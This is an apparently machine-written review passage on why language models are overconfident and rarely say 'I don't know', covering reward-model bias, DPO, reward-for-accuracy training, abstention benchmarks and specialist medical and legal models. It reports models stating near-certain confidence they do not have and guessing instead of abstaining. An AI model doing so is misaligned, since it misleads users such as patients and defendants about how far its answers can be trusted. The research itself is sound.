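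This result is about which markers a model chooses when asked for them. Nine finished chat models included a hedge or booster in only about 5% of their replies to ordinary exam questions, so the researchers wrote 49 prompts, most of which asked the model to express its certainty, explain its reasoning, or both. Across these prompts, 20% of replies had boosters and 14% had hedges, though the smallest Llama 2 chat model used more hedges than boosters. Answers with boosters were right 53% of the time and answers with hedges 32% of the time, so the models' choice of marker was somewhat related to accuracy, but they used boosters far too often.

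To find out why, the researchers tested a public reward model that its developers had trained on human comparisons. They gave it questions about capital cities, with replies phrased in 30 common ways. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, boosted ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. If these scores work as in the formula for RLHF given earlier, the reward model would expect a rater to prefer a plain statement to a hedged one with probability

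$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(4.03 + 1.86)}} = 0.997.$$

The predicted win rate is 94% for a boosted reply against a hedged one, and 96% for a plain reply against a boosted one. This ordering explains why the chat models make plain statements by default and use boosters when a prompt asks them to express their certainty.

The human comparisons used to train the reward model show a far weaker preference. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the texts that raters chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. Boosters were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. When the researchers compared the categories in pairs, raters chose texts with neither 9% more often than either hedged or boosted ones.

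Even that small gap may reflect a preference for accuracy rather than a dislike of hedging. Hedged answers were more often wrong in the models' own replies, so a rater who cared only about accuracy would also reject more of them. Comparing texts that differ only in the hedge would settle this. One of the four datasets also appears from its name to be synthetic, so some of these preferences may not be human.

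It is unclear how such a small difference in the data became such a large one in the reward model, but the test may be part of the reason. Replies in the human comparisons could differ in length, accuracy and detail, so a hedge would matter little. The test's questions about capitals removed most of those differences, and their answers are short and settled, so "I think" looks like a flaw. A reward model might penalise hedges much less in a long reply about whether to stop taking a medicine.

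Preference fine-tuning can also increase hedging. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), researchers used DPO to train LLaVA 1.5 7B, a model that answers questions about images, on preferences from another AI model instead of human raters. Hedges became 2.3 times as common across three sets of questions, and phrases such as "appears to be" about doubled. The researchers suggest that the model picked up the style its AI judge preferred. DPO itself doesn't favour confident wording, and developers could presumably use it to make a medical assistant more cautious.

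### Why DPO can raise probabilities without anyone liking confidence

DPO can inflate token probabilities whatever the raters think of hedging. For each pair of answers, let $\Delta$ be how much training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The loss for the pair, and its slope, are

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\beta\Delta), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \Delta} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta),$$

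where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The slope is always negative, so widening the gap always reduces the loss. It does get flatter. When $\beta\Delta$ is 4, the slope is about 4% of its starting value, but it never reaches zero. Huang and colleagues argue that when a model doesn't know the fact in question, it can still reduce the loss by making its favoured answer ever more probable.

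Disagreement among raters would stop this. If 70% of raters preferred one answer and 30% the other, and the data included all their votes, the best value of $\beta\Delta$ would be $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, about 0.85. But a typical dataset lists each pair once, with one winner, so the training loss is the same as if every rater had agreed. Next-token training has less of this problem because a large body of text often includes conflicting answers to the same question.

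The formula shows that DPO keeps favoring a larger $\Delta$, but not how much the model changes in training. Developers usually stop after a few passes over the data, and $\Delta$ can grow because the rejected answer becomes less likely, even if the preferred one never becomes very probable. The Tülu results are better evidence that DPO affects confidence in practice. Between supervised fine-tuning and DPO, first-token entropy fell and the share of confident answers that were wrong rose by nearly half.

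### Stated confidence on professional questions

Reward models may also favour high percentages. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of chosen and rejected answers from a benchmark and added a random confidence score to each, either 0 to 3 or 7 to 10. Reward models usually gave a higher reward to an answer with a high confidence score than to the same answer with a low one, even if raters had rejected the answer. All the reward models they tested had this bias, though some much more than others. The bias was weaker when the prompt did not ask for a confidence score.

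Leng and colleagues then compared models' stated confidence before and after preference fine-tuning. They used two pairs of models, one for PPO, a common RLHF algorithm, and one for DPO. After fine-tuning, the models gave more of their answers the highest confidence scores. The tests included professional questions from MMLU on accounting, law, medicine and teaching.

In their main experiment, however, ECE changed very little on those professional questions. The table covers two models that answered without reasoning first. Average confidence is accuracy plus ECE, which is correct if the model was overconfident at every confidence level.

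| Training | Llama 3 8B: accuracy (%) | ECE | Average confidence (%) | Mistral 7B: accuracy (%) | ECE | Average confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 48.0 | 0.431 | 91 | 50.3 | 0.413 | 92 |
| Ordinary PPO | 50.5 | 0.408 | 91 | 49.9 | 0.430 | 93 |
| PPO with requests for confidence | 50.1 | 0.495 | 100 | 48.7 | 0.457 | 94 |
| PPO with a retrained reward model | 50.2 | 0.385 | 89 | 50.2 | 0.372 | 87 |
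| PPO with an adjusted reward | 48.0 | 0.332 | 81 | 50.5 | 0.369 | 87 |

Before any RLHF, both models stated about 91% confidence on professional questions and got half of them wrong. Ordinary PPO left this almost unchanged, though Llama's ECE fell slightly because its accuracy rose. Leng and colleagues say ordinary PPO worsens calibration, which is true of some of their other tests but hardly of this one. The models had mostly learned to state high percentages by the end of supervised fine-tuning. The study had no base models, so it can't show whether they learned this in pretraining or in supervised fine-tuning.

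The third row has the strongest evidence that the reward model raises stated confidence. Ordinary PPO used prompts that didn't ask for a confidence score, so the reward model would rarely have rated an answer containing one. When Leng and colleagues added such a request to a quarter of the single-turn prompts, Llama's average confidence rose to nearly 100%. With the same prompts and a reward model retrained to penalize high confidence in rejected answers, it was 89%. A biased reward model can therefore push stated confidence almost to its maximum, but only if the answers it rates during training include confidence scores.

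The last row uses a simpler correction. It removes the confidence score from the reply, gets the reward $\hat r$ for the answer alone, and compares it with a running average of recent rewards, $\bar r$. The final reward is

$$r = \hat r + w(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5),$$

where $s$ is the stated confidence between 0 and 1 and $w$ is 2. Suppose the average reward is 1. An answer that earns 3 and states 90% confidence gets a bonus of 2 × 2 × 0.4 = 1.6. One that earns −1 and also states 90% loses 1.6, but it would have gained 1.2 by stating 20%.

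This correction needs no answer key, so developers could use it for open questions such as whether to settle a lawsuit. But it teaches the model to be confident when the reward model scores its answer highly, even if the answer is wrong. It also left Llama overconfident, with an average confidence of 81% and an accuracy of 48%. Llama's AUROC stayed close to 0.5 under every kind of training in the table, so the correction lowered its confidence overall without teaching it which legal or medical answers to doubt.

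Leng and colleagues also adapted the retrained reward model's loss to DPO. In a Mistral 7B model that had already been through DPO, this reduced ECE on the professional questions from 0.432 to 0.257. Ordinary DPO on the same data reduced it to 0.365, so some of the reduction came from the extra training data.

### Rewards for being right

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers can make a model more confident, even though it has no raters to pass on their dislike of hedging. Suppose the right answer is 21 days for 70% of a set of questions about court deadlines and 30 days for the rest, and a model can't tell which questions are which. Text prediction would teach it to give the two answers probabilities of 70% and 30%. If it gets one point for each right answer instead, a model that answers in those proportions averages 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 points, while one that always says 21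 days averages 0.70. The reward therefore pushes the model towards complete certainty in an answer that is right 70% of the time.

This kind of reward also gives the model no reason to report doubt. "Definitely 21 days" and "possibly 21 days" earn the same point. Developers could change that by subtracting a Brier penalty. If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence, the reward becomes

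$$R = y - (c - y)^2.$$

If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the model earns an average of 0.20 points by stating 100% confidence and 0.36, the highest possible average, by stating 60%. The model scores best when it reports its real chance of being right.

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, mostly at Amazon) cites several attempts to calibrate stated confidence through reinforcement learning, including *Beyond Binary Rewards* by Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025). Its own experiments concern token probability instead. The researchers trained three Qwen3 models on 500 examples from CommonsenseQA, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with reinforcement learning using a right-or-wrong reward. The table gives ECE, with accuracy in brackets.

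| Model | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Right-or-wrong reward | Reward plus correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.299 (67.5%) | 0.074 (68.6%) | 0.244 (73.7%) | 0.160 (73.7%) |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.210 (77.0%) | 0.088 (79.1%) | 0.170 (81.8%) | 0.129 (79.2%) |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.168 (80.5%) | 0.060 (81.3%) | 0.148 (83.8%) | 0.106 (82.4%) |

This is weaker evidence against reinforcement learning than it first appears, because the models were extremely overconfident to begin with. Yaldiz and colleagues call them base models, although they appear to be the finished chat versions of Qwen3. Adding accuracy to ECE suggests that their average confidence was already 97% or 98%, and that the reward raised it by only about one percentage point. The experiment therefore shows that a right-or-wrong reward doesn't remove overconfidence, but it can't show that such a reward created it.

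The two methods differed in more than the reward. Supervised fine-tuning trained the models to answer immediately, while the rewarded models reasoned first. As noted earlier, reasoning first is enough to make a model nearly certain of its final letter. Yaldiz and colleagues confirmed this by replacing the models' reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different answer. The models switched to the new answer 92% to 100% of the time and were still almost certain of it. Much of supervised fine-tuning's advantage in the table could therefore come from skipping the reasoning.

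*Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) suggests that the usefulness of a model's confidence depends heavily on when it is measured. Before a model trained with reinforcement learning began to reason, its confidence was a poor guide to whether it would solve the problem. After it finished, its confidence was the most useful of the methods compared for picking out reliable answers. Models trained by supervised fine-tuning on another model's reasoning had more similar confidence across their attempts, which made their confidence less useful. This fits the idea that the reasoning contains information about uncertainty that the final answer letter does not.

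Yaldiz and colleagues also looked for cautious answers that the reward could have reinforced. They drew 64 attempts at each question from the untrained models. In 95% to almost 100% of these attempts, the final answer had a probability above 0.99, so there was almost no caution to reinforce. Their correction adds a loss term that, when the final answer is wrong, pushes the model towards giving every option equal probability. This reduced ECE in all three models and lowered accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points compared with the ordinary reward.

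### Assigning responsibility

Preference fine-tuning is the stage most consistently linked to overconfidence as measured by token probability. DPO raised confidence in the Tülu models, on the medical exam, and in the Mistral 7B line described earlier. General-purpose supervised fine-tuning may have harmed calibration just as much in the Tülu models, depending on how much of the change came from the prompt, but supervised fine-tuning on the right questions can repair calibration. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers made the Tülu model somewhat more overconfident on trivia but not on the medical exam.

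Preference fine-tuning plausibly makes models' wording more confident, but the evidence is thin. The only comparison that separates it from supervised fine-tuning uses one family of old GPT-3 models, and the human preference that would explain the effect is small. The LLaVA result suggests that the effect depends on whose preferences developers train on. A researcher could run a much better test with the released Tülu models by asking all four copies the same medical and legal questions and counting hedges, boosters and plain statements after each stage.

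Stated confidence on professional questions was already far too high before RLHF, so a developer who removed preference fine-tuning would probably still have a model whose stated confidence in its legal answers is 90%.

These results are also relevant to reasoning models trained without preference fine-tuning. Such models might hedge more than assistants trained on human ratings. But there is little reason to expect their token probabilities to be well calibrated, because rewarding right answers pushes a model towards certainty even without human raters.

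## Tracing where "I don't know" comes from

Post-training makes models more certain of their answers, but it is also when developers teach them to decline to answer. Without it, a model might give more accurate probabilities but almost never say "I don't know". Abstention therefore has to be compared separately in base and chat models.

### Abstention before and after chat training

Researchers can tell a chat model to reply "I don't know" when it is unsure. A base model usually needs example questions with answers instead, and the number of examples answered with "I don't know" will affect how often the model gives that reply. Researchers can also add "Unknown" to a list of options, or let the model reply freely and have a judge decide whether it abstained.

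*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets and includes more than 35,000 questions that nobody could answer as written. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. A separate language model judged the replies, counting any that admitted ignorance, added caveats or pointed out a problem with the question. Its labels matched human labels 88% of the time.

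They tested Llama 3.1 before and after each stage of the Tülu 3 recipe described earlier. The table shows how often each model abstained on unanswerable questions and how accurate it was on answerable ones, both averaged over the datasets.

| Stage | 8B: abstained (%) | 8B: accuracy (%) | 70B: abstained (%) | 70B: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 44 | 42 | 49 | 50 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 43 | 65 | 57 | 70 |
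| After DPO | 53 | 74 | 67 | 79 |
| After reinforcement learning | 51 | 75 | 66 | 79 |
| Meta's own chat version | 66 | 70 | 64 | 74 |

DPO raised abstention by ten points at both sizes, although it also made the smaller Tülu model's token probabilities more overconfident on trivia. The judge counted caveats as abstention, so the increase suggests that DPO made the models' wording more cautious when a question had no answer. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers reduced abstention slightly. Meta's post-training brought the 8B model to 66% abstention, compared with 51% for Tülu, so the choice of training data seems to matter at least as much as the choice of stages.

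The base models' abstention rates are surprisingly high, given that these models supposedly answer everything. Part of the reason may be the judge's broad definition of abstention, which could include off-topic answers and lists of several possibilities. The Tülu models also had an advantage, because their training data included examples from one of the benchmark's sources.

Supervised fine-tuning made models much worse at abstaining on one kind of question, those that lack essential details. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few such questions. A client who doesn't say which state they live in is asking this kind of question.

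Results differ when models are offered an "Unknown" option. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, added one to true-or-false logic problems and tested base and chat versions of Gemma 4 in four sizes. In the two smallest sizes, the chat version was more accurate but also chose "Unknown" more often on problems it could have solved. On one set of problems, each point of accuracy gained came with about one extra point of needless abstention. The difference nearly disappeared in the two largest sizes.

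Ling and colleagues also found that adding the option raised the log-probability of "Unknown" in the last layers of Olmo 3 7B by 13.9 after supervised fine-tuning, 4.7 in the base model, and 0.6 in a version that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Any model might give a word more probability after seeing it in the prompt, but the differences between versions suggest that models learn to use such an option during supervised fine-tuning.

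Models partly learn just the form of "I don't know". Three commercial chat models chose "Unknown" on 34.5% of the answerable logic problems. When Ling and colleagues repeated those problems without that option, the models got 66% right, compared with 50% expected from guessing. If the models either solved each problem or guessed at random, they solved about 2 × 0.66 − 1 = 32% of them. They also chose the third option almost as often when it was an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean". But their abstentions still depended partly on the problem, because they chose "Unknown" on 85% of the problems where it was correct.

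### Recognising an unfamiliar name

If a base model already has some internal record of which facts it lacks, chat training may not have to teach it this. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues looked for such a record in Google's Gemma 2. They asked the model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and called an entity known if the model got at least two right and unknown if it got them all wrong.

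They then used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four types. One feature responded to the invented player Wilson Brown but not to LeBron James. The autoencoders had been trained on the base model, so these features existed before chat training.

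The same features controlled refusals in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues asked the 2-billion-parameter version 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made it refuse nearly all of them, as well as a question about a famous player. Removing that feature made refusals much rarer, and strengthening the "known" feature made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

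Strengthening a feature this way is crude because the added signal was about twice the size of the model's normal activity at that point. Removing the feature gives better evidence that the model ordinarily relies on it. Google also reports fine-tuning Gemma 2 on examples that encourage refusals. Most likely, pretraining produced the recognition signal and fine-tuning connected it to refusal, although the refusal tests covered only chat models.

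The connection often fails. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, compared the scores that ten chat models gave to possible first tokens of a reply. If $z_c$ is the highest score for a token that begins an answer and $z_a$ the highest for one that begins an abstention, the margin

$$\Delta = z_c - z_a$$

is positive when the model leans towards answering. The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, with an average AUROC of 0.81 for telling them apart from answerable ones. Even so, it was still positive for 27% of unanswerable questions.

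Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to answer or say "I don't know" to a small part of each model, typically about 5% of its components. Components in earlier layers pushed towards answering, and those in later layers pushed against it, often too weakly. A small classifier that read these components made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did by default, so the models had information that their replies did not reflect. The study did not include base models, so it cannot show whether pretraining or chat training created the early push towards answering.

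Recognising names wouldn't help the defendant with the court deadline much, because nothing in her question is unfamiliar. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested whether models could learn to refuse in such cases by fine-tuning them on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 wrong answers replaced with refusals. The refusals didn't carry over well to errors that drew on real associations with a familiar subject. The models refused in only 28% of those cases, or 33% with another version of the training. Many professional mistakes are probably of this kind.

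### From confidence to abstention

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether models also abstain based on their confidence in a particular answer. They asked GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each and recorded its token probabilities. Then they asked the questions again with abstaining as a fifth option. In the new prompt, they warned the model that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did, and that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

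GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its first-round confidence predicted these abstentions far better than the question's difficulty or subject did. After a temperature correction, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%. The correction required a temperature of 4.1, so the raw probabilities were extremely overconfident, but they still separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUROC of 0.90.

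GPT-4o's decisions about which questions to answer reflected only part of that information. It was right on 69% of the questions it chose to answer, up from 64% when it had to answer all of them. With an AUROC of 0.90, a model that answered only the 43% of questions it was most confident about should get roughly 90% of them right.

To test causation, Kumaran and colleagues changed the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B. They found the direction in that activity that separated high-confidence from low-confidence questions, then shifted the activity along it while the model responded to 500 new questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of them with the strongest shift towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest shift towards high confidence. Between those two settings, accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59% to 54%.

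This is good evidence that something inside the model controls abstention, but it may not be only confidence in the answer. The researchers defined high confidence as a large gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for the abstain option. The direction they found could therefore reflect a reluctance to abstain as well as a belief that the answer is right. The researchers tested only chat models, so the study doesn't show when this control developed.

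Abstention also depended heavily on the model and the prompt. Kumaran and colleagues excluded the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B from the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions.

### Fine-tuning on facts the model never learned

Supervised fine-tuning can teach guessing too. Suppose a sample answer to a legal question cites a case that the base model never learned. One such example rarely teaches the model the case, but many can teach it to answer legal questions with a specific citation, even when it hasn't learned a relevant case. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) credit Gekhman and colleagues (2024), among others, with establishing that unfamiliar facts in fine-tuning data increase made-up answers.

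Becker and colleagues tried removing the unfamiliar facts. They split about 3,500 sample answers into separate claims and asked the base model, Qwen3 4B, five questions about each claim. If it couldn't recall a claim consistently, another model removed that claim from the answer. They then fine-tuned the base model on the revised answers and asked it for biographies of 500 people. The table compares the results with those from two other training sets and from the chat model released by Alibaba, which makes Qwen.

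| Training | Biographies declined | Claims supported by Wikipedia (%) | Number of supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sample answers | 4 | 36.0 | 5,061 |
| Claims with low token probability removed | 3 | 45.1 | 5,043 |
| Claims the base model couldn't recall removed | 252 | 56.2 | 2,561 |
| Alibaba's own post-training | 243 | 60.5 | 6,100 |

The rise from 4 refusals to 252 may have come partly from refusals in the revised training set, because the rewriting model could replace a sample answer with a refusal when too little of it remained. The rise therefore doesn't prove that unfamiliar facts had been suppressing "I don't know". The method in the second row only deleted claims, and it made the biographies more accurate but left refusals at almost zero. Removing unfamiliar facts seems to reduce invention, but getting a model to decline probably also requires examples of declining.

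Nearly all the refusals concerned people about whom the ordinary fine-tuned model had made things up. However, the refusals also cut the number of supported claims by half.

### Why tests reward a guess

Even if developers know how to teach models to abstain, the accuracy scores they use to choose models reward guessing, as Kalai and colleagues argue. Kalai and colleagues also give a confidence threshold for tests that penalise errors, which follows from a short calculation.

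Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer loses $L$ points. If the model's best answer has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns an average of

$$p - L(1-p) = p(1+L) - L.$$

This is greater than zero, the score for abstaining, only when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

Suppose a chatbot thinks there is a 60% chance that the defendant has 21 days to respond.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score for answering "21 days" | Confidence needed | Better choice |
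|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | above 0% | Answer |
| 1 | 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 | above 50% | Answer |
| 3 | 0.60 − 1.20 = −0.60 | above 75% | Abstain |

A wrong date could harm a real defendant far more than a right one would help. If the harm were 19 times as large as the benefit, the chatbot should answer only when it was more than 95% sure. The formula leaves out hedged replies such as "It's probably 21 days, but check your summons," which are often better than either answering outright or saying "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that scoring should eventually account for such replies.

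"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives a little, but under its grading instructions an abstention could still score lower than a fair answer containing factual errors.

Scoring by accuracy alone can rank models in the wrong order. On SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong, because it declined most questions. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, o4-mini would score −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini −5.

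Kalai and colleagues then used SimpleQA to test whether accuracy scores discourage a simple safeguard. A model answered each question twice and abstained if the answers disagreed. The table shows average scores per question when the prompt did not mention how answers would be marked.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with safeguard | Score with one-point penalty | Same, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
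| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The safeguard lowered every model's accuracy and raised every score that included a penalty. A developer who watched only accuracy would reject it.

The researchers also stated the marking scheme in the prompt, offering partial credit for abstaining, which creates the same incentive as a penalty for wrong answers. If an abstention earns 0.75 points and a wrong answer earns nothing, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% confident. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9, all four still scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by declining every question. This means that fewer than 75% of the answers they chose to give were right at a penalty of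 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9.

The experiment shows that caution lowers accuracy scores, but not that developers trained their models to guess for this reason. The scores can't be the whole explanation, because models from companies that faced the same benchmarks differ too much. Subtracting right and wrong answers from the total suggests that Claude Opus 4.5 declined about a third of the questions without being told to, while Gemini 3 Pro declined about 1%.

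### Reasoning training

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers can create the same incentive during training, since "I don't know" never earns a point. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) found that standard training of this kind could reduce refusals of unanswerable questions by more than 80%. When they replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable mathematics problems, the models regained much of their ability to refuse, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. Some of the improvement carried over to factual questions.

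Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the chat models they were built from. Abstention fell from 66% to 46% in DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and from 71% to 43% in s1.1 32B. It fell even in mathematics and science, which the reasoning training had focused on. When a problem lacked necessary information, the reasoning models often made it up and solved the completed problem. Their written reasoning contained more expressions of doubt than their final answers did.

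Rewards can't have directly caused the loss in these two models, because both learned to reason by imitating other models' worked solutions. Such solutions nearly always end in an answer, much like the exam keys in pretraining text. The loss isn't inevitable, since OpenAI's reasoning model o1 abstained on 66% of the questions, close to GPT-4o's 69%.

Adding a penalty for errors is not an easy fix. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3 14B with rewards that penalized wrong answers and found no consistent improvement, though it used only 504 questions. A separate model that decided which answers to show worked better. On TriviaQA, it let the system answer 31% of questions instead of 20% and reduced errors among those answers from 23% to 14.5%. On a second set of questions, the system still scored worse than it would have by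 always abstaining.

Models can also learn the wrong rule for abstaining. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested Trust-Align, which teaches models to decline whenever the documents they receive don't contain the answer. On a benchmark that also accepted answers from memory, a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 49.1% to 22.7%. Accuracy fell only to 44.9% for another model of that size, which learned to abstain through reinforcement learning.

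### Recent models and medical questions

Abstention rates still vary widely between models. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight late-2026 models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, with an option to abstain. When the correct answer was among the options, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol abstained on 0.2% of questions, the Gemini models on about 6%, the Claude models on 36% to 49%, and ChatGPT Astra on 63%.

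The researchers then replaced the correct answer with another wrong one, which left abstaining as the only good choice. Every model abstained more often, but the increases were modest, and only two of the eight were statistically clear. High abstention in this test therefore seems to reflect general caution more than an ability to notice that no option is right. The benchmark reports abstention rates rather than scores with a penalty for errors, so it can't show which model best balanced answering and abstaining.

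Models rarely abstain on medical exams. Ling and colleagues added an "Unknown" option to 500 MedQA questions, and three commercial models chose it between 0.6% and 2.5% of the time. Adding the option did not reduce any model's errors. GPT-5.4-nano answered 17.2% of the questions wrongly without the option and about 17.6% with it, even though it chose "Unknown" on 2.5%.

Unlike the questions above, some medical questions in *AbstentionBench* have no answer, because the researchers removed all information about the patient. Some models recognised almost none of these as unanswerable, though the answer options may have encouraged them to pick one. In law, the chat models in the federal court-case study also rarely declined to answer.

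### What each stage contributes to declining

Pretraining appears to give a model some ability to recognise unfamiliar names, but to do little to teach it to say that it doesn't know them. Supervised fine-tuning can connect that recognition to a refusal, and the Gemma 2 experiments are the best evidence that it does. The result depends on the sample answers used in fine-tuning. Answers full of facts the model never learned encourage it to make things up. The model also won't learn to ask for missing details from examples that always supply an answer.

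Preference fine-tuning increased abstention in the Tülu models, so a developer who removed it to improve calibration might also lose some useful refusals. But this is only one training recipe, and other raters or reward models could have the opposite effect. The case against rewarding only right answers is stronger, because the reward formula clearly favors guessing over abstaining, and Shi and colleagues found a large effect. In Tülu 3, where the stage using this reward was short and came last, abstention fell by only one or two points.

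None of these stages reliably trains a model to detect when a patient or client has left out something essential. Supervised fine-tuning made the Tülu models worse at this, and a signal for unfamiliar names can't detect that a patient's weight or a client's state is missing.

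## Using specialist medical, legal and finance models as a test

Specialist models made by continued pretraining can help test whether a model's confidence comes from its source text. In continued pretraining, developers train an existing model further on documents from one field, with the same next-token loss as before. Medical journals hedge a lot and textbooks hedge less, so if confidence comes from source text, extra journals should make a model more tentative and extra textbooks should make it more assertive. If confidence comes from post-training, neither should have much effect until developers change the chat training.

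Text from a specialist field also teaches facts, which complicates the test. If training on journals makes a model more accurate, the model will look less overconfident even if it is as sure of its answers as before. Many so-called medical and legal models also complicate the test because they had no continued pretraining, or had it mixed with other things.

### What developers added to each model

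A specialist model is a clean test of whether overconfidence comes from pretraining text only when its specialist training consists entirely of text from the field. If its developers also mixed in exam questions or sample conversations, the question format could have changed its confidence. If they only fine-tuned it on questions and rated answers, it tests the effect of post-training, regardless of its name.

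*Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg et al., 2024) lists the starting model and training text for seven medical language models. Four were adapted using only medical text and one using a mix of medical and other text. The developers of the other two did not disclose what they used. The table includes five of these models, plus a legal model and a medical model with different training recipes.

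| Model | Starting model | What developers added | What it can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron 7B and 70B | Llama 2, base | Clinical guidelines and PubMed articles | Field text |
| BioMistral 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, chat | PubMed Central articles | Field text added after chat training |
| BioMedGPT-LM 7B | Llama 2 7B Chat | PubMed articles | Field text added after chat training |
| Clinical Camel 70B | Llama 2, base | Shared ChatGPT conversations, 20,000 PubMed articles, 4,000 exam questions | A mixture |
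| SaulLM-7B | Mistral 7B, base | Legal text with instruction data mixed in | A mixture |
| Llama 3.1 8B UltraMedical | Llama 3.1 8B (unclear whether base or chat) | Medical questions and instructions, then preferences | Post-training |

To train the legal model SaulLM-7B, Colombo, Pires and colleagues (2024) collected 94 billion tokens of court opinions, legislation, company filings, patents and other documents, and kept about 30 billion after removing duplicates and noise. The most common ten-word phrases in the remaining text come from patent examiners' rejections, such as "rejected under 35 U.S.C. 103 as being unpatentable over". This language is much less cautious than that of a legal advice memo. The team also added two large instruction collections, FLAN and Super-NaturalInstructions, to the pretraining data, so even the base version of SaulLM-7B was trained on examples of following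 instructions.

The larger models in this family have the same problem. *SaulLM-54B & SaulLM-141B* (2024) describes adding legal instructions and general chat data during annealing, the last stretch of pretraining. The legal instructions helped more at that stage than in instruction fine-tuning.

UltraMedical is at the other end of the table. *UltraMedical* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection of about 410,000 medical instructions, slightly more than half of them exam questions. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the sample answers. Where an answer key existed, the team checked the answers against it and discarded the wrong ones, so the examples are mostly confident, correct solutions. GPT-4 then ranked replies from several models to provide data for preference fine-tuning. Tsinghua C3I Lab's model card for the Llama 3.1 version, *Llama 3.1 8B UltraMedical*, describes supervised fine-tuning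 and preference training but mentions no continued pretraining.

Finance models need to be sorted in the same way. Bloomberg trained its finance model, BloombergGPT, from scratch on a mixture of financial and general text, so there is no parent model to compare it with.

### BioMistral after three billion tokens of journals

*BioMistral* (Labrak, Bazoge and colleagues, 2024) has the most direct published test of a text-only model against its parent. The researchers translated ten sets of medical questions into seven languages and measured the token probabilities of the answer options. BioMistral's expected calibration error (ECE) was 1.4 to 3.3 percentage points lower than its parent's in six languages and 1.6 points higher in Chinese. Average ECE across the seven languages fell from 0.172 to 0.152. The researchers say that calibration also improved in English, but their table has no English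 column.

The two models were about equally accurate on the translated questions, so extra knowledge probably doesn't explain the drop. The inherited account predicts a drop, since medical papers often hedge.

Another explanation is possible because BioMistral started from a chat model. Chat training often makes token probabilities too high, and next-token training tends to make them more accurate again. Three billion tokens of almost any text, hedged or not, might therefore have corrected some of the error. The study has no control that would separate the two explanations, such as the same chat model trained on three billion tokens of encyclopaedia articles.

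The amount of extra training text was also small. Labrak and colleagues chose an amount that they could train on one and a half times in 20 hours with 32 graphics processors. Olmo 3's developers used up to 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining, about 2,000 times as much. A two-point shift after so little extra text does little to rule out a larger effect from hedged or unhedged text throughout pretraining.

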